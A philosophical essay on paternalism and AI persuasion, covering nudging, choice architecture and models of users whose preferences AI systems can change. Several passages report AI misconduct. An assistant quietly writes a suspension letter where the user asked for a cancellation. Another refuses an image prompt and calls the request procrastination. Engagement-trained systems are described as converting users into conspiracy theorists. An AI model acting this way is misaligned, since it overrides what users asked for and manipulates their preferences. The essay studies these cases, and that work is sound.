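Some writers also doubt that a person's will should carry this much weight. Groll asks why an ability to judge well should protect someone who isn't using it and is about to make a bad choice. Koepke accepts that there may be a middle course. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, holds that the strongest objections to paternalism concern welfare, because officials make mistakes too, people's needs differ, and protection can stop people from learning. On this view, a blanket block may still be a bad policy, since users differ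 in how much they would gain from being challenged, and people who never meet opposing arguments get little practice answering them.

### What other accounts of autonomy imply

Some philosophers think people are autonomous when they would endorse their beliefs and desires after reflecting on them and on how they came to have them. By this standard, a blanket block is too broad because it prevents many changes that users would endorse. But whether a user asked for a change matters less on this view than it does for Koepke. Someone who asks an assistant to stoke their anger at an ex-partner may not endorse the result once they have calmed down. Users may also be glad to have heard a good argument they never asked for.

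How the assistant persuades also matters on this account. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) describes self-authorship as reflecting and deliberating on the reasons for one's most central beliefs and values. If an assistant tells a user that they should leave the church they grew up in but gives no reasons, the user may have evidence that this is right without understanding why. An argument gives them reasons to examine. Someone who values self-authorship could therefore support blocking bare verdicts about such questions but oppose blocking arguments.

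Others tie autonomy to competence. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended "soft paternalism", which allows the state to stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. This could justify restricting what assistants say to users who are delusional or very drunk, but not to everyone. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a traveller is about to cross an unsafe bridge. You may hold him back if you can't warn him, but otherwise a warning is enough. A strict block would rule out the response Mill prefers, because the assistant couldn't try to change the traveller's mind about the bridge.

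J. D. Trout argues that cognitive biases are so widespread and so hard to correct that typical adults may not be competent decision-makers. Koepke replies that observers can't reliably tell a choice distorted by bias from one that merely looks unreasonable to them, so governments acting on Trout's view would override choices people were entitled to make. Trout's view also gives little support to a developer, since its employees have the same biases as its users.

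Relational accounts hold that autonomy depends partly on how other people treat you. The philosopher John Christman points out that a paternalist's actions can help determine whether the other person is autonomous. So a developer can't simply measure how well users reason and choose a policy to match, because the policy can affect their reasoning. People who get used to an assistant that never disagrees with them may become worse at handling disagreement, which would seem to justify the block. An assistant that argued with lonely people for hours a day could also make them less independent. Relational accounts don't settle whether blocks are justified in general, but they give developers a reason to look at effects over months as well as in single conversations.

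### Nobody owes anyone an argument

Withholding help can be paternalistic even when the person has no right to it, as with Shiffrin's carpenter. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, gives the example of politicians who cut unemployment insurance because they think it harms the unemployed by discouraging work. The politicians only withhold money, but the cut is paternalistic if that is their reason for it. A defender of blocking can say that an assistant takes nothing away from users by declining to argue with them, since they can still read a book or ask a friend. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims a right to persuasion, but it doesn't show that blocking isn't paternalistic.

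Galley extends the point to persuasion. David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and learns that his waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing, because he decides she is too irrational to follow it. Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically, even though she never asked for his opinion, because he relies on his own judgement of what she can understand. The obligation he breaches is prima facie, so other considerations can override it. Galley also confines it to moral and political questions, and it doesn't apply if David keeps quiet because Rebecca has six tables to serve or because he finds such conversations uncomfortable.

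Someone who agrees with Turner might say that David's motive reflects badly on him without making his silence wrong. But a developer is in a more awkward position, because it prevents an assistant from answering people who have started a conversation, while David only failed to start one. Suppose a head librarian forbids the staff to recommend books, on the grounds that readers take recommendations too seriously. No reader had a right to a recommendation, but readers who learned of the rule could reasonably object to the reason for it.

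### Distrusting the assistant and not the user

A developer might answer that the block is a precaution because it distrusts its own system, which may invent evidence or have learned to win arguments by methods nobody intended, and not because it has a low opinion of its users. Galley describes a case that supports this reply. Simon is sure that his government should act on climate change, but he knows little about the science or the ethics. If he decides not to persuade his friend Natalia because he doubts his ability to present clear and reliable information, he hasn't treated her paternalistically.

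The objector can respond that distrusting the assistant involves some distrust of the user, since bad arguments do harm only if people believe them. This is true, but it weakens the case for blocking only slightly, because even an intelligent reader can't recognise every invented study, and saying so is no insult. Hausman similarly compares nudges to handrails, which builders put on stairs because people in general are prone to fall.

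A better response is to ask whether the developer acts as if the assistant were the problem. A pharmacist who withdraws a contaminated medicine explains the fault and sells the medicine again once the manufacturer has fixed it. If the pharmacist then kept it off the shelves because customers might misuse it, contamination would no longer be the reason. Similarly, a developer that sincerely distrusts its assistant should relax the block as the assistant improves, and should consider telling users about the risk and letting them decide. Warnings may not work against an assistant that is very good at misleading people, and in that case caution can justify keeping the block even for users who accept the risk. But it can't justify permanently blocking arguments that the developer has good reason to think are sound.

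### When persuasion is the insult

According to Tsai, you can treat someone paternalistically by giving them good reasons, which suggests that silence is sometimes more respectful. As Galley explains the view, persuasion is paternalistic when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence for their own good, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on their deliberation so that they can't work through the reasons on their own. In Tsai's main example, Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy, but her father, Peter, thinks she will get it wrong. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and other material in favour of law, and he isn't open to her persuading him otherwise.

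Galley accepts that Peter behaves badly, but blames the way he goes about it. Peter could have mentioned one article Claire had missed, admitted that the decision was hers, and listened to her answer. An assistant could easily repeat Peter's mistakes, since it can produce a dozen statistics in seconds for someone who mentioned a career decision in passing. It could also fail to take the user's replies seriously, by restating its case or by giving in at once to avoid friction.

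*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) offers another explanation, that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This explains why a request matters so much. If Claire had asked her father for the best case for law school, the same statistics would have been a favour. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve it. Claire's request would remove most of this complaint too, because she would have invited her father into her inquiry.

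Because persuasion can be insulting, an assistant has a reason not to lecture people who haven't asked, but this isn't a reason to refuse people who have. Silence can also be disrespectful. If Peter's reason for saying nothing had been that he thought Claire couldn't understand the figures, he would have been no more respectful than David.

### Protecting other people

The remaining objection is that a block protects third parties and public debate, so it isn't paternalistic. Dworkin's third condition supports this because it requires the paternalist to act *only* for the good of the person affected.

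Motives are often mixed, though. Hausman mentions a possible test, on which a policy counts as paternalistic only if its makers would have adopted it for paternalistic reasons alone. This test is lenient on developers, because almost any block has some public benefit and few companies know what they would have done otherwise. Autonomy as authority suggests a stricter test. Van Oosterum distinguishes two ways of understanding the exclusion of a person's good. It may restrict what is allowed to motivate the paternalist, or what can justify the act. On the second reading, a developer has to set aside the benefit of saving users from their own mistakes and ask whether protecting other people is enough to justify the block.

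A blanket block on AI persuasion may well be justified for political persuasion at scale. But it also applies to a user who wants to be talked into taking up the cello, and it plainly isn't justified there.

Some blocks also restrict one group to protect another. Dworkin calls a government ban on manufacturing cigarettes to protect smokers "impure paternalism", because the smokers had accepted the risk. Similarly, a developer who forbids a fitness company to build a persuasive coach on its model restricts the company, but also overrides the judgement of customers who knowingly signed up for persuasion. If the company had concealed the persuasion, the customers would not have accepted it, and the ban would be more like a rule against pollution.

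### Three users and one letter

Suppose three students each ask an assistant to help them write a letter withdrawing from a nursing course. Amina also asks it to talk her out of withdrawing if it can. Jonas doesn't ask for this, but he would be grateful for a good argument against withdrawing. Ruth has spent six months on her decision, has heard every argument from her parents, and would resent hearing them again.

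The argument from authority is strong in Amina's case. Like the diner who asks for a recommendation, she has decided whom to listen to, so the assistant wouldn't be intruding. If the developer has the assistant reply that only she can decide, because it thinks students in her position are too easily swayed, it shows her the disrespect that the objector complains of. The developer could still have the assistant refuse for other reasons, such as evidence that it gives bad career advice. The argument also requires that Amina's request express her own judgement, which it might not if she were writing during a panic attack.

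Jonas is like Ernest, who had never thought about whether he wanted help. Sabina mistakenly treated a likely benefit as permission, and an assistant that launched into the case for staying would make the same mistake, though a milder one because Jonas can ignore it. Galley would add that the developer shouldn't keep the assistant quiet out of contempt for Jonas's reasoning. The assistant could ask Jonas whether he wants to hear the other side. The question may influence him by hinting that there is a case for staying, but he would still decide whether to hear it, so a block strict enough to forbid the question is hard to defend.

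Alternatively, the developer could ask all new users whether they want the assistant to challenge them. This resembles the required choice that Koepke prefers to a default, though Thaler and Sunstein would point out that many people find such questions a nuisance. If the developer makes restraint the default and lets users turn it off, the default nudges them towards restraint, and Jonas may never discover that he could have asked to be challenged.

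The authority that entitles Amina to a challenge also entitles Ruth to go without one. Even if an argument might benefit Ruth, that is no reason to press it on her. A developer who removed every restraint in the name of autonomy would be replacing her judgement with its own.

Jonas and Ruth have sent the same message, so the assistant can't tell which of them it is talking to. If persuasion wrongs people when it goes against their will, restraint is the better default, because it spares Ruth an unwanted lecture and doesn't go against anything Jonas has decided. But the assistant shouldn't withhold facts that bear directly on the letter. If Ruth could save a term's fees by withdrawing a week later, the assistant should tell her. Hausman doesn't count giving people relevant information as paternalistic, and Ruth can still send the letter today.

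## Can an assistant avoid influencing its users?

People who accept the argument from unavoidable influence think that holding back also affects users. They would therefore reject a developer's claim that an assistant leaves Ruth alone if it writes her letter and adds nothing. The argument is older than AI assistants, and its best-known version is about the order of food in a cafeteria.

### The cafeteria

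Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of the foods they come to first. She could arrange the foods in the order she thinks would make customers best off, pick an order at random, pick the order that would make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend the random order or the fattening one.

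An opponent of paternalism would want the cafeteria director to give customers what they would choose on their own. But if customers mostly take whichever comes first, salad or burgers, there may be nothing they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director can't avoid affecting what people eat, so she should affect it for the better. They call the anti-paternalist position "a literal nonstarter".

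Sunstein and Thaler have good evidence that the way options are arranged can affect what people choose. In one study they cite, initial enrolment in a pension plan rose from 49% to 86% when employers signed up new staff automatically and let them opt out. They also compare car insurance in two states. New Jersey's standard policy was cheap and gave drivers no right to sue unless they paid more. Pennsylvania's included the right unless drivers gave it up for a lower premium. About 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the right, while 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that people in the two states wanted different things.

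An employer could set no default and make everyone choose. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this arrangement also has effects. More people enrol than under an opt-in plan, but fewer than under automatic enrolment.

### Four things that might be unavoidable

Defenders of nudging have said, almost interchangeably, that paternalism, nudging and choice architecture are inevitable. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, separate these three claims from each other and from the claim that people's surroundings inevitably influence them.

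Paternalism is easy to avoid. A cafeteria director who arranges the food to maximise profit, or at random, isn't acting for her customers' good. She can also avoid nudging, for example by moving the desserts so far away that getting one takes real effort, since a nudge has to be easy to resist. An assistant that refuses to write a letter isn't nudging the user either, because it withholds the help instead of presenting it differently.

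Choice architecture is also avoidable, if it means arranging things with their effects in mind. In *Expanding the Nudge*, Grill (2014) describes a city that designs a park based only on cost and beauty. A Zen garden may lead people to meditate and an open lawn may lead them to play football, but if those effects played no part in the decision, the city has not designed the park to change behaviour.

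Only influence is unavoidable, because any order in which the food is displayed will affect what some customers eat. Ivanković and Moles consider this true but trivial, because critics of nudging accept it.

Koralus (2025) argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that even this claim needs limits. For many choices, a large number of equivalent wordings give about the same results on average. Researchers have to work hard to find reliable framing effects, some of these effects fade with experience, and one analysis found no evidence for nudging after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. So a developer needn't worry about the effect of every adjective in a reply. But Koralus's point is about different ways of saying the same thing. An assistant also has to decide whether to raise a subject at all, and a reply that mentions the user's savings isn't equivalent to one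 that doesn't.

There is also some evidence that an assistant can influence people while trying to stay out of their decisions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed dilemmas that were not their own with one of three language models. The models withheld recommendations and left the decision to the participants. With all three models, participants' priorities shifted on average towards more personal concerns, but their favourable ratings of the conversations did not reflect this. The shift was temporary, and talking the dilemmas through might have caused it whatever the models did, but withholding recommendations clearly did not prevent it.

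### Being subject to someone else's will

Critics of nudging can accept all of this and still object to Sunstein and Thaler's conclusion. In the passages that Collins quotes, Hausman and Welch accept that layout and wording will shape people's choices whether or not anyone plans it, and that shaping choices must be permissible when it can't be avoided. But they think deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have chosen just as badly without it. Similarly, if a steep hill makes you turn back, someone has steered you only if they built it to keep you out.

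Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls this the objection from alien control. One agent has alien control over another if it has the power to influence the other's life and the other doesn't control that power. Schmidt quotes Grüne-Yanoff, who argues that merely giving a government the mandate to nudge reduces its citizens' liberty, because it increases the government's arbitrary power over them. On this view, a government can't avoid influencing people, but it should refrain from planning that influence. A defender of blocking could similarly argue that an assistant will affect its users anyway, but a block at least stops the developer from using the assistant to impose the developer's will on them.

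Schmidt thinks the objection fails if the people being nudged control the nudger. Suppose you want to eat less sugar, so you give your partner the key to your sweet cupboard, on the condition that you can have it back with a day's notice. Your partner now interferes with your choices but doesn't impose anything on you. Schmidt argues that transparency and democratic control can give citizens similar power over government nudges, and that such nudges can then help contain private companies, which nudge people who have no comparable control over them.

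By this standard, a block does little for users. The developer keeps the power to influence them and can lift the block whenever it likes, as OpenAI did when it dropped "Don't try to change anyone's mind" after nine months. Users would have more control if the block were a setting they could change.

### Carolyn, James and Naïve Bill

Ivanković and Moles answer Hausman and Welch differently, arguing that a person who knows enough about the effects of an arrangement can't choose to leave them unplanned.

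Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and can predict roughly what customers will take under each possible layout, including the current one. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine and complains that she is manipulating him into eating healthily. Carolyn replies that she had to use some layout, and that she would have known the likely effects of whichever one she picked.

Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and understands the effects of only one layout. Ivanković and Moles think his customers have a fair complaint if he tries it out on them, because he could have used any other layout without knowing what it would do.

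Carolyn and Bill can both move the trays, but to control the effects on customers, they also need to know what moving the trays will do. Carolyn has this control whatever she decides, while Bill has it only when he uses the layout he understands.

In the next part of the story, angry customers get Carolyn sacked. The remaining staff, who know nothing about layouts, happen to put the food in nearly the same order. The cafeteria then hires James, who is as knowledgeable as Carolyn. He sees what the layout does and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles can't see why the customer would have less reason to complain about James than about Carolyn. If they are right, an expert's decision to leave things as they were doesn't count in favour of the result.

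This conclusion goes against two distinctions that many people make. One is between acts and omissions, since doing harm often seems worse than letting it happen. Ivanković and Moles don't reject the distinction in general, but they think it hardly matters when someone can reliably predict an effect and easily prevent it.

The other distinction is between what people intend and what they foresee. Suppose a manager puts iron-enriched food in the best spot. Most customers benefit, but the food could seriously harm anyone with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. The manager doesn't want to hurt these customers, but she is accountable if she knew about the danger. Ivanković and Moles argue that she would be just as accountable if she had found the food already there and left it. They also cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged foreseen harm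 as if it had been intended.

Knobe's experiments are weak support because, as Ivanković and Moles acknowledge, people usually didn't judge foreseen benefits in the same way. Being accountable for an outcome is also different from imposing your will on someone. If you see your teenage son about to get a terrible haircut and say nothing, he may later ask why you didn't warn him. But you haven't imposed the haircut on him, and you can reasonably answer that it's his hair. James can't give this kind of answer if he likes the layout because of what it makes people eat. He might be able to if he thinks their diet is none of his business, although his customers didn't ask for the layout in that case either.

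Grill avoids some of this difficulty by not claiming that planned influence is inevitable. He argues that planning influence is not wrong in itself. If a city chooses the warning sign for a power station that makes people most careful, it intends to change their behaviour, and nobody minds. Grill concludes that leaving an artificial setting as it is requires the same justification as changing it, provided that the change would cost nothing. He allows that untouched wilderness may be special, but an assistant's replies are artificial. Grill also holds that people who design such settings should pursue only aims that are their legitimate concern. Preventing electrocution is clearly a city's concern, but defenders and critics of blocking disagree partly about whether a user's career is an AI company's concern.

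Ivanković and Moles stress that their argument makes steering permissible for someone in Carolyn's position but is neutral about the direction, so it doesn't require her to put the salad first. She might help customers follow their own diets, choose whatever is least costly for them, or prefer a more natural order, and each option needs a separate defence. A developer could therefore accept the whole argument and still block persuasion for another reason, such as the danger to elections.

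### How much Carolyn has to know

The argument applies only to people who can predict the effects of their options, but Ivanković and Moles set the standard fairly low. Carolyn needs a good record of predicting which food a change will promote most and which it will hold back most. She may sometimes be wrong, and she needn't quantify her predictions. For example, she might realise that giving a vegan dish the most prominent place would irritate a crowd of meat eaters, and so put it in the second most prominent place.

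She also doesn't have to predict what any individual will do. Casino designers can't tell whether a particular gambler will stay at the roulette table, but they can arrange things so that most gamblers leave with less money than they brought.

Someone can meet the standard in one setting without being an expert. Ivanković and Moles imagine a prison warden who must paint the walls either red or green and has good evidence that red makes inmates more aggressive. The warden has to choose a colour knowing the likely result. Somebody who understands only some of the available options falls short, because they could choose one whose effects they can't foresee.

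Critics have suggested several ways to escape the argument. One is to get people to reflect, since asking them for reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of wording. Ivanković and Moles imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how layouts influence people and has her staff remind students to think. Jeff, a final-year student, takes this seriously for a while. Then he gets busy with exams and his social life and stops noticing the posters, and the layout affects his lunch again. People can't reflect on everything. Users would probably also come to ignore a notice under the chat window that the assistant may influence them, especially as people often use assistants to save themselves some thinking.

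Another suggestion is to keep experts like Carolyn out of the job. Ivanković and Moles concede that this is sometimes possible. But it becomes harder as knowledge about behaviour spreads, and it can leave customers vulnerable to their own bad habits or to companies that exploit them. They mention in a footnote that AI might one day eliminate the role of choice architect, though they think this is far off. In one sense it has already happened, because no employee chooses the words of an assistant's reply, but employees still choose the training data, the rules and the tests. They resemble an official who instructs a hundred cafeteria managers. If they avoided studying the assistant's effects, training could still favour wording that sways people without anyone at the company knowing.

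The last suggestion is to choose at random, so that nobody steers anyone. Ivanković and Moles find it hard to imagine what a randomly designed park would be, or how a doctor could explain a diagnosis at random. A random cafeteria layout might also put the iron-enriched food where it does the most harm. If Carolyn first rules out the harmful layouts, she is again choosing layouts by their effects, and she might as well rule out the useless ones too.

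An assistant could randomise more easily than a doctor. Language models already pick their words partly by chance, though their training sets the odds. A developer could also have the assistant choose at random whether to argue with a user or keep quiet. No user could then complain that the developer had singled them out. But the developer might still be able to predict how many users in a thousand would change their minds, and it would have chosen to make arguing one of the options.

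### A resignation letter

Suppose a user called Owen tells an assistant that he is going to quit his job to trade cryptocurrency full time. He asks only for a resignation letter. The assistant could write the letter without comment, ask him one question first, argue against the plan, or refuse.

If the assistant silently writes the letter, Owen can resign within a minute. He may take the lack of comment as a sign that the plan is reasonable, or he may read nothing into it, as most people would with a word processor. A question such as "How long could you live on your savings?" delays him a little and suggests that savings matter, but he can answer it however he likes. An argument about how traders lose money might persuade him, or it might irritate him into defending the plan more firmly, as with Carolyn's meat eaters. If the assistant refuses, he has to spend ten minutes writing the letter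 himself, and he may feel judged.

All four replies could influence Owen, so the developer can't say that any of them has no effect. But these are guesses about what might happen, and the argument requires predictions of what will happen.

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) studied which replies people prefer by giving 1,649 US adults and a range of language models ten dilemmas. One was almost the same as Owen's. A user with little saved and no new job has had a bad day at work and wants a letter resigning immediately. The assistant could go through the user's finances and alternatives before helping, which might seem like lecturing, or it could just write the letter, and the user might regret a hasty decision.

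Mitic and colleagues report results for this case together with those for a low-stakes case about satire. Across the two, people chose the option that put the user's autonomy first 54% of the time. The newest OpenAI, Google and Meta models in the study never chose it, the newest DeepSeek model chose it once in 35 trials, and Anthropic's and xAI's chose it about 30% of the time. In the satire case alone, 74% of people chose it, so probably well under half did in the resignation case. Many people therefore seem to want the assistant to say something before it writes the letter, at least when somebody else is resigning. These results help in deciding what an assistant should do, but they don't show how each reply affects the people who get it.

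An experiment in Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) comes closer to that. Yang gave 360 participants the same history with an assistant and the same instruction to cancel something, and varied how the assistant responded. When it openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they did send carried out the instruction. When it quietly wrote a letter of suspension instead of cancellation, 75% sent the substitute, including 11 people who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel.

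After a result like this, a developer knows fairly well how two kinds of reply affect a group of users. It could learn as much about Owen's case by giving different replies to people who ask for resignation letters, then asking them six months later whether they had quit and whether they were glad. Until it does, it is more like Bill than Carolyn, because it may know that arguments often persuade people but not how a question or a letter without comment affects them.

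This seems to reward ignorance, because a developer could avoid responsibility by never running the study. Grill answers that designers' decisions change once they know that such knowledge exists, even if they don't have it themselves. They then have to either use it or actively avoid it. It also seems fair to hold a developer accountable for effects that it could easily have discovered. For example, a company that tests which replies keep people subscribed has little basis for claiming that it didn't know how its replies affected them.

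An assistant may also predict more than Carolyn can. Ivanković and Moles say that she couldn't foresee the angry customer's choice without intimate knowledge of his tastes and values. An assistant that remembers months of conversations with Owen might have some of that knowledge, but it could easily overestimate how well it knows him. Yang describes a user who asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day and pointed out that several were also supposed to be the last. It called the requests procrastination and refused to help.

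Even if the developer could predict all the effects, Owen's case would differ from the cafeteria because he has asked for a letter, while Carolyn's customers haven't asked for the food to be in any particular order. The developer can defend the bare letter by pointing to Owen's request and saying that the job is his to give up, and neither reason depends on predicting the outcome.

Koralus argues that a liberal government can't reject the distinction between acts and omissions, even if someone might reject it in personal morality, because there are many things a government has no right to stop. Similarly, a developer has no general duty to talk people out of bad decisions just because it can foresee some of them. So given Owen's request, it is reasonable to write the letter without comment. Asking him a question would also be reasonable, since he hasn't objected to one.

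So if replying with only the letter is right, a block that forbids both the question and the argument gets the right result here, but not because that reply is neutral. If Owen had also asked, "Do you think this is a mistake?", the developer could no longer defend that reply by saying that the letter was all he asked for.

### What Owen wants, and where he got it

This defence of the bare letter takes Owen's wish to be a trader as given. Kniess, whom Ivanković and Moles cite, points out that people's surroundings shape their goals as well as how they pursue them. Moving the burgers to a corner for one day won't stop anyone from liking them, but children who eat in the same cafeteria for ten years may come to like the food it puts first.

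Kniess uses this against Sunstein and Thaler, who want to help people reach their own goals without interfering with the goals themselves. If steering people's choices for their own good is justified because influence on those choices is unavoidable, then unavoidable influence on their goals should justify steering their goals too. Sunstein and Thaler would then have to give up the liberal part of their view. If they deny that unavoidable influence on goals justifies steering them, they can't use the same argument for steering choices. Ivanković and Moles avoid this dilemma because they never claim that inevitability supports steering people towards their own good.

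The point is awkward for developers who say that their assistants only help users get what they want. Owen may have become interested in trading during months of conversations with the assistant, which cheerfully explained price charts and congratulated him on his gains. His request for a letter is still his, since nearly everyone's ambitions come partly from other people. But the developer would have less right to treat the plan as if it had played no part in it. It would also be hard to judge the assistant by asking Owen later whether he is happy with how things went, because the assistant may have affected what makes him happy.

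Koralus is more worried about millions of people making decisions with the help of a few centrally controlled systems. People find out what they value partly by making decisions, and societies learn because people try different things and see what works. If one model of a good decision filters everyone's choices, fewer people will try the options it rules out, and people will take longer to notice if the model is wrong. Koralus gives the example of pension plans that enrol everyone in index funds by default. The funds may suit most savers now but could serve them badly if the economy changed, and savers who never had to think about investing would be less able to adapt.

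Koralus thinks an assistant would make things worse in one respect by fitting its influence to each user, because users would have no shared experience to complain about. People can argue about a warning label on a sugary drink, by contrast, because everyone sees the same label.

Koralus offers little direct evidence for these predictions about how people will use assistants, but Mitic and colleagues provide some indirect support. They estimated how 23 models and a group of human participants weighed five values, including safety, honesty and autonomy, and found that the models were only about 39% as spread out as the people along each dimension. Users who switch assistants may therefore get less variety than they expect. A block wouldn't remove this problem, because users would get the same restraint everywhere if every developer adopted it.

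Koralus would like assistants to ask Socratic questions that help people think, instead of guiding them to answers chosen in advance. In Owen's case, this favours the question over the argument. The assistant would still influence him by choosing what to ask. A question about his savings directs his attention to risk, while one about what he dislikes at work directs it to the reasons for leaving. An open question, such as what he would want to have in place before he resigned, lets him decide more of what to consider.

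## What counts as doing nothing in a training objective

A developer who wants the assistant to ask Owen one open question and otherwise leave his mind alone still has to train it to do that. If the training penalises changes to Owen's preferences, the developer needs a baseline for what he would have wanted without the assistant's influence. Nobody can observe that, so the developer has to assume it.

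### A model of users who change

Most methods of training AI systems treat a person's wants as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they can change. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes with certain probabilities, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

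To this they add the user's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything in a person that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs, moods and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, or way of scoring what happens. The system's actions can change θ, and so can change the standard by which the user judges those actions. Sometimes no policy is best under the reward functions of every cognitive state the user could end up in, so somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

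To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has a null action, and they call the policy of always taking it the inaction policy. Users still change under this do-nothing policy, because people change anyway. The sequences of cognitive states they might go through, with their probabilities, make up the "natural reward evolution". A policy influences the user if it produces any other distribution:

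P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing)

This broad definition covers side effects as well as changes the system gains from, and it treats a good argument and flattery alike. It also makes the influence of the do-nothing policy zero by definition.

That stipulation is hard to apply to a conversational assistant. Carroll and colleagues want to compare the user's life with the system to their life without it, but an assistant can't be absent from a conversation that someone has started. The nearest thing to a null action is an empty reply or a refusal. But if the assistant refuses to write Owen's letter, he may feel judged and reconsider his plan. A developer who uses refusals as the null action will count that effect as no influence.

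### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him go back to his usual self. His two selves score the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | +10 | −100 |
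| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it at each step. Doing nothing earns 10 per step, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and +100 at each later step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, although he would hate the idea beforehand.

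Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement work roughly like this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training an assistant on people's ratings of finished replies creates a similar problem. The rater judges the reply after reading it, when flattery or an omission may already have swayed them.

### Judging by what the user wanted at first

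A developer could try to remove the incentive to change Bob's mind by scoring everything according to what he initially wants. If changing his mind can't change the score, the system seems to have no reason to do it. This works if Bob starts out as his usual self, since the best policy is then to do nothing.

If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his wants, the system's best policy is to keep showing him the theories. If he drifts back to his usual self, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. This is an example of lock-in, in which a system holds a person to earlier preferences they might otherwise have left behind. Recording his wants again from time to time may not help, because if he is still locked in, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

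Carroll and colleagues also describe a more ordinary case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. In another example, a person and a robot play a cooking game in which people come to like whichever job they do. If the player starts out wanting only to deliver finished dishes, a robot scored on that initial preference has an incentive to stop the player from picking up an onion.

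In these cases a measure meant to protect people's minds gives the system a reason to interfere with them. Someone who objects to blocks on grounds of autonomy should find this worse than the chatbot saying nothing, because Charlie might then have changed his own mind.

Scoring by initial wants can also push people away from those wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike it and score his life at −10 at every step. The best policy according to his original ambition is still to turn him into a poet and keep him one.

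Carroll and colleagues regard this as a bad outcome but allow that readers may disagree. The case is less clear-cut than Bob's, because Derek had already accepted that poetry might make him unhappy. But it refutes the idea that a system can leave someone's preferences alone by ignoring changes in them, since Derek's preferences changed because the system served his old ones.

### Following the natural course

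People's wants also change without any AI system, so a developer could score each action by what the user would have wanted at that point under the do-nothing policy. A system trained this way needn't hold Charlie to his unhealthy patterns if he would have outgrown them by himself. But it doesn't help Derek, because he would still have wanted to be a poet if left alone, and so the system still pushes him to become one.

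A stricter version makes the natural course a requirement. The system may serve users' wants as they arise, but only with policies under which those wants develop exactly as they would have anyway. This rules out converting Bob and recruiting Derek. As Carroll and colleagues point out, it also rules out helping people improve on their natural course. A tutor under this requirement couldn't give a pupil a love of algebra that the pupil would never have acquired alone.

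Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence when it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every self the user could become rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. They compare this requirement to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which says people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was good for them.

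Under the requirement, each possible self can veto any policy it considers worse than inaction. Inaction therefore always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does. Carroll and colleagues say this will happen in many settings, and suggest that a developer who finds no other acceptable policy should ask whether to build the system at all.

Requiring unanimity can also permit more than one might expect. For example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his aim to three so that he drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because all his possible selves prefer the result to inaction. Their agreement about the outcome does not make frightening him a respectful way to reach it.

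The table gives the best policy under six objectives. Bob starts out as his usual self. Diana, whose case comes next, starts out tired.

| What the score counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's satisfaction at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Initial wants | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Only the next step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
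| What the user would have wanted under the do-nothing policy | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no change to the natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Benefit to every possible self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

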